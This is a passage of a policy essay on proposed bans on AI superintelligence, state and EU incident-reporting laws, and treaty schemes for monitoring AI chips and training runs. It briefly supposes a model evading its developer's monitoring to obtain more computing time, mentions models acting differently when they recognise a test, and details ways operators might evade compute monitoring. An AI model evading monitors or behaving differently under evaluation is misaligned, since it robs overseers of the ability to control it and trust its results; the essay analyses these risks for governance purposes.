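A prosecutor would need to prove only recklessness, not intent to break the law. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means that a person knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals unaffiliated with a company, could receive fines and up to 20 years in prison. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets associated with a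 violation. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains is a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although the federal penalty for making an atomic weapon is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years.

Besides these permanent bans, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The largest training runs in 2025 probably used ten times that many. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 20,000 H100s would reach the threshold in under 12 days.

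The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause without voting to extend it, by withholding the department's funding, and a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department could inspect models before release, monitor them throughout their life cycle, and order the owner of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it. This resembles the licensing system that Tegmark defended against Ball, except that no company could get a licence for superintelligence. The prohibition in the 2025 statement would end once scientists and the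 public were satisfied, whereas this one would last until Congress repealed it.

### Whether the bill covers models already in use

In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in Reason that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier developers already have. His best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which states that AI models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. He also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and adds that most of the acceleration came from the company's use of AI in its research. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill separately bans AI that can "automate" research, without the qualifier "greatly".

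The sponsors have publicly conceded much of this. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. Yet in the press release he promised that the bill would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The sponsors want to pass the bill partly because some current models have these abilities.

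They do offer an alternative to destroying such models, which is to remove the dangerous capabilities under the department's supervision. Its usefulness depends on whether engineers can remove one ability and leave the rest intact. A model uses much the same skills to find security flaws as it does to write and repair software, so a company might have to remove a lot of legitimate capability to make its model legal.

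Schlangen's objection is right on the broadest reading of the text. On a narrower reading, to "automate the process" means to carry out all of it, from the first idea to the finished model. A model that writes code for human researchers would then be legal. Casar's phrase "instead of humans" fits this reading, and American courts tend to resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. However, a model that doubles the speed of research could fairly be said to "greatly accelerate" it, even if humans are in charge.

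The trait concerning deception is broader still. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, deceived humans whenever it bluffed, and nobody thinks it could lead to superintelligence. It would be illegal if a court treated the six listed traits as dangerous by definition, but probably not if a prosecutor also had to show that Pluribus's bluffing "could lead to" superintelligence.

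As Tom's Guide notes, the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But a broad reading would prohibit the most capable models, which are better at research and hacking, so the chatbots most likely to remain legal are the weaker ones.

Casar later proposed a smaller measure. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He thought it should be a priority for the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Act provides little guidance because, as Schlangen notes, it mentions the term recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

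The new bill would need its own definition of recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes it as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". If a law used those words, a company could comply by having one employee approve each step, even if the employee barely understood it. If the law forbade AI from contributing to the next model at all, it would prevent programmers from using ordinary coding tools. A workable ban has to fall between these, perhaps by limiting how much of the research AI may do or by requiring people to make certain decisions. In either case, inspectors would need to know in detail how a company divides its work between people and machines.

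### Proving that a system is superintelligent

Criminal laws usually concern something a jury can observe, such as a death or a false tax return. A ban on superintelligence makes guilt depend on what a machine can do, even if it has never done it.

To convict someone under the first definition, a prosecutor would have to show that the system exceeded humans in most domains, and that the defendant knew of that risk and disregarded it. Evidence of the system's abilities would come mainly from tests. A model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and the time allowed for each problem, so both sides could honestly produce conflicting results. Models may also perform differently when they recognise a test.

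Testing doesn't help with the second definition, because nobody can run an experiment in which a machine overthrows the government. The jury would have to rely on expert opinion. Hubinger and Ball would give very different testimony, since their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of at least a thousand.

The bill partly addresses the problem of timing by punishing anyone who "attempts to violate" it, so a prosecutor need not wait for a finished superintelligence. But to prove an attempt, the prosecutor must normally show that the defendant intended the result. A company's advertising supplies this proof if it names superintelligence as the goal, but not if it calls the same system a research assistant. Few companies would keep using the word "superintelligence" once the law was in force.

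The phrase "could lead to" might not survive a constitutional challenge, because American courts strike down criminal laws too vague to give people fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was too much. A judge deciding whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would face a similar task, with no stated level of probability and no past cases.

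However, the Court did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A charge that a particular model helped testers design a pathogen would be much closer to those laws. The Court's objection therefore applies less to the six listed traits than to the general phrase that introduces them.

### Capabilities, traits and compute thresholds

A definition by capability describes what people fear, but nobody can apply it with confidence until the system exists. Traits appear earlier, and testers can look for them one at a time, but a definition by traits also covers many systems that would never become superintelligent. A compute threshold is easier to apply because an inspector can estimate total compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run, but it can overstate or understate the danger.

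Under the Sanders–Casar bill, training a weather model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would require a federal charter, even if the model could only forecast the weather. If another developer used distillation and only 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that was very good at AI research, the charter requirement would not apply. The ban on precursor traits would still cover that model, which a rule based on compute alone would miss.

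If a developer uses one model to write training examples for another, the law also has to specify whether the computation used to produce those examples counts towards the second model's total. If that computation does not count, the developer could move much of the work into the first model and stay below the legal threshold.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for a different purpose. It would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI (Congress.wiki, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Developers that did not cooperate would pay at least $1 million for each day they were in violation (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*).

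Hawley's bill also defines artificial superintelligence, but a system qualifies only if it works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds humans in most domains, and could change itself in ways that escape human control. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid a system for self-modification alone. An uncertain definition matters less in Hawley's bill, where it mainly guides what the evaluators study, than in the Sanders–Casar bill, where an error could send someone to prison.

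The Sanders–Casar bill uses these definitions better in its charter scheme than in its criminal ban. Under the charter scheme, companies above the threshold must come forward, and officials then examine their models for dangerous traits. If the threshold is too low, harmless developers have to fill in forms. The criminal ban on traits applies to systems of any size, and developers must work out for themselves whether they are committing a crime.

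### Laws that require reports and audits

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later refinement. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

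A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
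- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This is much narrower than a duty to report whenever a model enters another organisation's computers without permission. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only under the rule about deception. Lawyers could dispute that, because the models were being tested. A test of hacking ability is not designed to provoke deception of the developer, so there is a good case for a duty to report. But OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether the incident qualified.

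The 15-day reporting period begins when a company discovers an incident, so a company can detect one late and still comply with the law. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. A company that took two weeks to discover a reportable incident and then used its full 15 days would report it to the state about a month after it happened.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law in most respects, but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. The original version, which the legislature passed in 2025, banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban, so the law now relies on disclosure.

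Neither state requires an outside audit. Illinois will require one under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An annual audit does not depend on the company recognising and reporting an incident, so it might reveal one the company had misclassified.

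The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that amount or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also report, without undue delay, serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

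A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, turns "undue delay" into fixed deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The cybersecurity provision covers an incident like the Hugging Face attack far more clearly than California's law does. The code also requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

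The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work before the standards they need to judge the companies are settled. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president but does not break the law.

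| Text | Who it covers | What triggers a duty | Deadline | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Everyone; charters for systems of 10²⁵ FLOP or more | Work on a forbidden system; building or releasing an advanced one | Plan before development, approval before release | Federal inspection | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | New federal department |
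| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required | $1 million per violation | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models on the EU market, normally above 10²⁵ FLOP | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | Required by the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission, for sales in the EU |
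| White House Accord | Six signatories | Agreed dates | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | Yes | None | Nobody |

Suppose that hiding an incident is worth $10 million to a company. By the deterrence formula in the previous section, if the only punishment is a $1 million fine, the company does better to report only if the chance of detection exceeds 91%. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, so a 0.7% chance of detection would be enough. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company caught hiding an incident would also lose customers and face lawsuits. Still, the American fines are too small to deter much by themselves.

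Congress might replace the state laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, is a leading proposal for regulation. It would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates models, a firm legal basis and up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

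In exchange, states could no longer regulate the development of frontier models, although they could still regulate models after deployment and pass general laws that happen to affect AI. The Institute for Law & AI describes this as a compromise by Trahan, who had strongly supported more oversight. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists "independent verification organization" among the draft's defined terms, so outside examiners are meant to have a role. If the draft became law in this form, much of what California, New York and Illinois require could disappear, and the federal definition of an incident would matter more than any state's definition.

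### Who can order a company to stop

The attorneys general of California and New York can sue a developer for a fine, but neither state's law lets an official halt a training run. The European Commission can require a company to restrict the sale of a model, or to withdraw or recall the model. This power concerns the European market, and the AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches that market.

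Developers disagree about whether evaluators or officials should be able to block a model's deployment. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block deployment. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. But because Anthropic's proposal also concerns deployment, a company whose model failed might still have the model on its own computers and continue using it for research.

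Representative Ted Lieu said that the Commerce Department had used an export law to temporarily hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Lieu considers this an awkward use of the law. His own bill, from July 2026, would require companies to report incidents and provides for a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Under the bill, a report would lead directly to action, which the state laws leave to the company.

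The companies have also made their own promises to stop development. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if they cannot operate their technology safely. In 2023 Anthropic similarly committed to pausing if its models outpaced its safeguards. The sponsors complain that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, though they wrote this before Anthropic delayed its next training run.

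California's law gives such promises some legal force. A large developer has to comply with its own published framework, so it can be fined for breaking a promise to halt that the framework contains. But the company may remove the promise by rewriting the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### One model under both kinds of law

A hypothetical Californian company with annual revenue of several billion dollars uses 100,000 chips to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about a month and a half at the speed assumed earlier. The company intends to sell the model as a programming assistant. In the weeks after training, its staff discover that the model can plan experiments, run them and interpret the results well enough that a handful of people can supervise work that used to occupy hundreds. The company decides to keep the model to itself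 and use it to design the next one, and at this point nothing has gone wrong.

If the Sanders–Casar bill were in force and the pause had not ended, the training run would be illegal from the start. Inspectors would not need to know anything about the model's abilities, because the planned computation is 20 times the threshold. After the pause, the company would need a charter and have to submit its plan first. The department might approve the plan, since a programming assistant sounds harmless and nobody had predicted the result.

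The discovery would put the company in a much worse position. The company now possesses a model with the first trait on the bill's list. Its managers could no longer argue that they were unaware of any serious risk, and using the model internally would expose them to prison. They would have to turn to the department, which could supervise the removal of the ability or order them to disable the model.

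Companies have a reason not to look too closely at what their models can do, because a test that reveals a forbidden trait also produces the evidence for a conviction. The rule on recklessness partly corrects this, since managers who knew a trait was likely and avoided testing for it could still be guilty. A protected period for companies that report promptly and stop using the model would give them a better reason to test.

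The company would face much less difficulty under the existing laws. The automation of research is not a critical safety incident in California or New York, because nobody has suffered harm and the model has not deceived anyone, so California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines would not apply. Large developers must normally send California a summary every three months of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the state would learn of this model only if the company had made such an assessment. A candid summary would describe the automated research, but a company that saw no catastrophic risk in it might barely mention the research.

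From 2028, an auditor under the Illinois law might find the model, perhaps after the company had used it for most of a year. An auditor under the White House Accord might find it sooner. Either could criticise the company's controls, but the company could keep using the model.

If the company had planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have notified the Commission because of the amount of computation. Once it decided to keep the model for its own research, it could argue that the AI Act no longer applied. Signatories to the code of practice are supposed to consider a model's ability to automate AI research when they assess risks, so European officials have at least identified the problem. But their strongest remedy is to take a model off the market, and the company never put this one on the market.

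Suppose the model later evades the company's monitoring to obtain more computing time, and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incident is now reportable in California and New York, and the states learn of it within days, but by then the next model may be almost finished. Here, a report triggered by a model's capabilities would be far more useful than one triggered by harm.

A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would close part of this gap. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The hypothetical company would have to explain its new methods before anything went wrong, and its managers could do so without confessing to a crime. The disclosure would also supply the facts that Casar needs for a precise ban on recursive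 self-improvement.

Officials who learned of the model in this way would still need the authority to act. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* urges Congress to create a special committee of both chambers to address automated AI research, arguing that the issue is too urgent for the usual pace of legislation. Until Congress grants that authority, the company's managers would decide whether to continue or stop.

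## Designs for monitoring computing hardware

Officials with the authority to stop a training run still have to find it in time. Most designs for enforcing a ban have them track the chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, argues that chips are necessary and detectable. Other resources are harder to monitor. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity has many other uses, and that stored data and algorithms take up very little space.

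The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how governments might use this to enforce a ban. It sets four limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must get approval first and accept monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

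The limit on chips is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. At 40% utilisation, slightly below the 50% assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, they need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (limit for existing models) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) |
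|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 128 | 2 days | 23 days | 7½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times for 16 chips, with 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed here.

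On either assumption, anyone with 16 chips could cross the lowest threshold within three weeks without an inspector noticing, so compliance with the duty to ask permission would depend on their honesty. The designers accept this because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

Training a forbidden new model this way would be much harder. Few developers would wait two years, let alone five, and finishing in six months would take about 160 chips. A developer could try to link ten clusters of 16 over the internet, which would cost around $5 million at 2025 prices. This would be illegal because the treaty counts linked clusters as one, but inspectors would have to discover the link.

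The chip limit is weakest against someone who starts from an existing model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the designers expect the weights of many of them to be public. With 16 chips, a developer could exceed the limit for further training in six months, or in 73 days under the designers' assumptions. This is a serious gap, because much of the recent progress in AI has come from post-training. The designers mention that the limit could be lowered to eight chips, but that would only double the time.

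### Finding the chips that already exist

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other members. A technical body under the Council would keep the registers and coordinate inspections.

Each government would first order owners to report every cluster above the limit. Officials would compare these reports with the sales records of chip makers and server companies, and interview people who build and maintain data centres. Under Scher and colleagues' timetable, officials would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth day, more than 100 by the hundredth day, and the rest within two years.

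The treaty is stricter than this timetable, giving governments 120 days to register every cluster. The longer period is more realistic, because the designers say that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and smuggling has already taken some chips out of the sales records. But two years is a long time to leave small clusters unregistered, since one with 100 chips could complete a forbidden run in under ten months.

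Owners could keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and be monitored there. A university with 50 chips would move them into a monitored building and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy chips, including broken ones that somebody might repair.

For the largest sites, the main problem is confirming that a rival government has declared them all. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips, using satellite images and signs of unusual power consumption. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

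Smaller sites are much easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. Around 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and most of the data centre industry has nothing to do with AI. A government could hide 20 clusters of this size in different places and train one model on all 100,000 chips. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres. If splitting up the work raised the cost by 30%, a determined government could easily afford it.

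Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should focus on tracking chips and treat the search for secret buildings as a supplement. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre, check their serial numbers, and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any.

### Following new chips from the factory

A register of existing chips would soon be useless if someone could secretly build up a second stock. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory these chips need. This memory also makes an AI chip easy to distinguish from a phone chip made in the same factory.

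Under the treaty, monitoring begins at the factory and continues through packaging, testing and assembly until someone installs the chip in a declared facility. An owner must give 14 days' notice and receive approval before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. If inspectors cannot monitor a factory, it has to stop making AI chips.

The treaty is stricter about the machines that make chips than about the chips themselves. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that built up its own factories and then withdrew from the treaty could produce chips for much longer. Sales of these machines therefore need the consent of both the United States and China, even when the buyer has signed the treaty. The more China's domestic chip industry can make for itself, the less these controls would restrain China.

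Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check random samples of chips, from the factory until the owner destroys them, instead of following every chip. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly diverted 1,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 3,000 chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. If the country has diverted only 160, enough for a forbidden run in six months, inspectors must ask to see about 19,000 for the same chance. Sampling can therefore find a large diversion with relatively few checks, but finding the small ones that matter under the treaty takes many more.

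### Checking what the chips are doing

Because the largest data centres could finish a forbidden run within hours, the treaty calls for continuous monitoring of what the chips are computing.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that inspectors have to verify: the owner's account of what the chips did is true, everything in that account is legal, the chips did nothing else, and the owner has no other chips. A violator will lie about whichever claim is hardest to check, so the system is only as reliable as its check on that claim.

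The simplest method is to turn the chips off, which inspectors can confirm by checking the power supply. The treaty requires this whenever inspectors cannot be confident that a data centre is complying. Governments could therefore start enforcing a ban at known sites before better methods are ready, but people would lose the AI services those chips provide.

A less drastic method is to slow down the connections between chips. When a developer trains a model on thousands of chips, groups of chips work through different examples and then exchange their proposed changes to the weights. In a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes. A group of chips that is only answering questions sends out far less, about 0.3 megabits a second if it produces 10,000 words or parts of words a second. A connection of one megabit a second would carry that text, but a single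 exchange of weight changes would take more than 18 days, and a large training run needs thousands of exchanges.

Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing anyone's code. One drawback is that images and video need faster connections than text. Another is that researchers are finding ways to train with fewer exchanges of data. A group of 128 chips could also exceed 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in seven and a half months. Much smaller groups would prevent this but run large models less efficiently. The method therefore suits a treaty with a higher threshold better than this one.

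Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic to infer whether chips are training a model. An operator might defeat this by running training 20% more slowly, so that the measurements resemble those of inference. To make such evasion harder, Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector temporarily read the code while the data centre runs an approved model, and record the measurements. Afterwards, the inspector would only check that new measurements match the record. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification a useful supplement, but too coarse to enforce rules about particular kinds of AI development.

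Repeating some of the work is a stronger test. The operator keeps a log of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors choose parts of the log at random, rerun the training they describe on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 5% of the log is false, 60 checks have a 95% chance of including a false part. But an operator might be able to construct results that pass the test without doing the work, so inspectors would need further tests for fakes.

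Finally, the inspectors have to show that the chips did nothing beyond what is in the log. They add up the declared work and compare it with the work that the chips could have done, a method called compute accounting. The totals rarely match exactly. To save memory, developers often repeat calculations during training, so a run logged as 10²⁵ FLOP might really take 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is five times the treaty's limit for a new model.

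In a large data centre, the accounts would have to be very precise. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so a training run just over the treaty's limit would use less than 0.1% of their time. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to have large margins of error. They designed their system to oversee thousands of chips working for months. In three months, 5,000 chips perform about 16 times as many operations as the treaty allows for one model. The low threshold gives the treaty a safety margin as algorithms improve, but it also makes violations harder to detect.

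Devices that read the data itself could be more precise. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors compare with the log. The best taps would have to sit inside equipment that manufacturers currently keep secret. Inspectors could read encrypted traffic only if the owner shared the key. A more ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to each AI chip in a sealed enclosure. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the log or limit the chip's connections. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it could destroy the chip.

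Manufacturers could also build the monitoring into the AI chip. The chip would run only approved system software and sign a record of everything it did. It could require a licence that expires unless inspectors renew it. This design would reveal the most, but anyone who broke the chip's security could falsify the records.

### What exists and what is still a design

The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals. Inspectors under an AI treaty could adopt this equipment quickly, but they may also have to work out what a computer is calculating, which nuclear inspectors do not have to do.

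Some of the chip technology is on sale too. Nvidia and other companies offer versions of Confidential Computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing the data to one another. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Developers have also released a limited open-source system for certifying how a model was made. Both are useful demonstrations, but neither involved a government trying to cheat.

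Such chips have a discouraging security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security technologies in 2024. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Baker and colleagues note that security has improved on some products, such as iPhones, but think the current and next generations of AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

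The table compares the main methods, using time estimates that Scher and Thiergart made in 2024.

| Method | What exists | What is missing | Estimated time to readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Routine use in arms control | Access to data centres | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups | Suitable networking equipment | Proof that new training methods cannot get around them | Under 1 year |
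| Power and network signatures | Studies that classified chip activity successfully | Evidence that they remain reliable over time and against disguise | Under 2 years |
| Re-running logged work | Published research on the method | A cluster that both sides trust, and better tests for fakes | 1 to 5 years |
| Location from signal delays | Secret keys in chips such as the H100 | Confidence that nobody can extract the keys | 2 to 4 years |
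| FlexHEG | Early designs | Finished devices and mass production | 2 to 5 years |

Some of these periods have already passed, but that does not mean the methods are ready. When Scher and colleagues published the draft treaty in November 2025, they knew of no significant progress towards secure on-chip monitoring and still expected it to take two to five years.

Even under pessimistic assumptions, the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that some agreements could be verified with existing hardware alone, and that rules for AI in data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. That might still be too slow if the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast for automated AI research is right. A ban that began before then would depend mainly on inspectors, slow connections and switched-off chips.

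### Responding to a violation

Suppose American intelligence officers suspect that China has a hidden data centre. Under the treaty, the United States notifies China, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the United States can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves it, China must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

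This procedure has two weaknesses. First, with 10,000 chips, the hidden data centre could finish a forbidden run in three days, before the explanation is due. Second, the Council approves inspections by consensus, so China could veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would look suspicious, but the Americans still would not know what was in the building.

If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The treaty also allows any member with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing a data centre. In an emergency, a country need not try sanctions first. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop when the danger is over. The other members promise not to retaliate.

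The threat of force is meant to deter governments that sanctions would not deter, but it is much more believable against a small country than against the United States or China. Either could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, whatever it had promised in the treaty. Between those two, enforcement would depend more on early detection and each government's fear of superintelligence than on the threat of force.

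A member may withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option that they left out of the draft, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips.

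### How much hardware governments would have to monitor

The draft covers far more than the data centres of frontier developers. It defines a cluster by its total computing power or memory, whatever the chips were designed for. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. An internet café with 54 gaming computers, each with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, would have slightly more. Under a literal reading of the treaty, the café would have to move its computers to a monitored facility. The designers want to avoid affecting hobbyists and acknowledge that their definitions need more work, so a final version would probably exempt the café. But an exemption for graphics cards would give violators a reason to collect them.

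Very few individuals own the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Most people would notice the monitoring only through the cloud services they use. A company renting chips for drug research, for example, might have to let inspectors check that it was not training a forbidden model. The technical body could exempt work on medicine or self-driving cars from the usual limits.

Scher and Thiergart would exclude most consumer graphics cards for now. Cryptocurrency miners have shown that people can pool large numbers of these cards, and pooling them to train AI would cause major problems for verification. But Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably discover a large pool. Monitoring every gaming computer would be much more intrusive, and Scher and colleagues doubt that it is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

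The exemption might not last. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, five or six chips would be as dangerous after one year as 16 are now, and after two years two chips would be enough. To prevent this, the draft treaty also restricts research on better algorithms and chips.

Baker and colleagues doubt that governments could indefinitely stop people from reaching a given capability. They see monitoring as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while society prepares defences against capabilities that will eventually spread. That role suits a pause of a few years better than a permanent ban, and the relevant clusters would remain fairly large during such a pause.

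### Privacy, trade secrets and state power

A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the site, and either side could refuse permission for the run. An American start-up could therefore have to reveal its methods to Chinese officials, and the data might include medical records or other personal information. The draft requires a log of who sees the data and forbids inspectors from taking copies away, but they could still remember the methods they saw.

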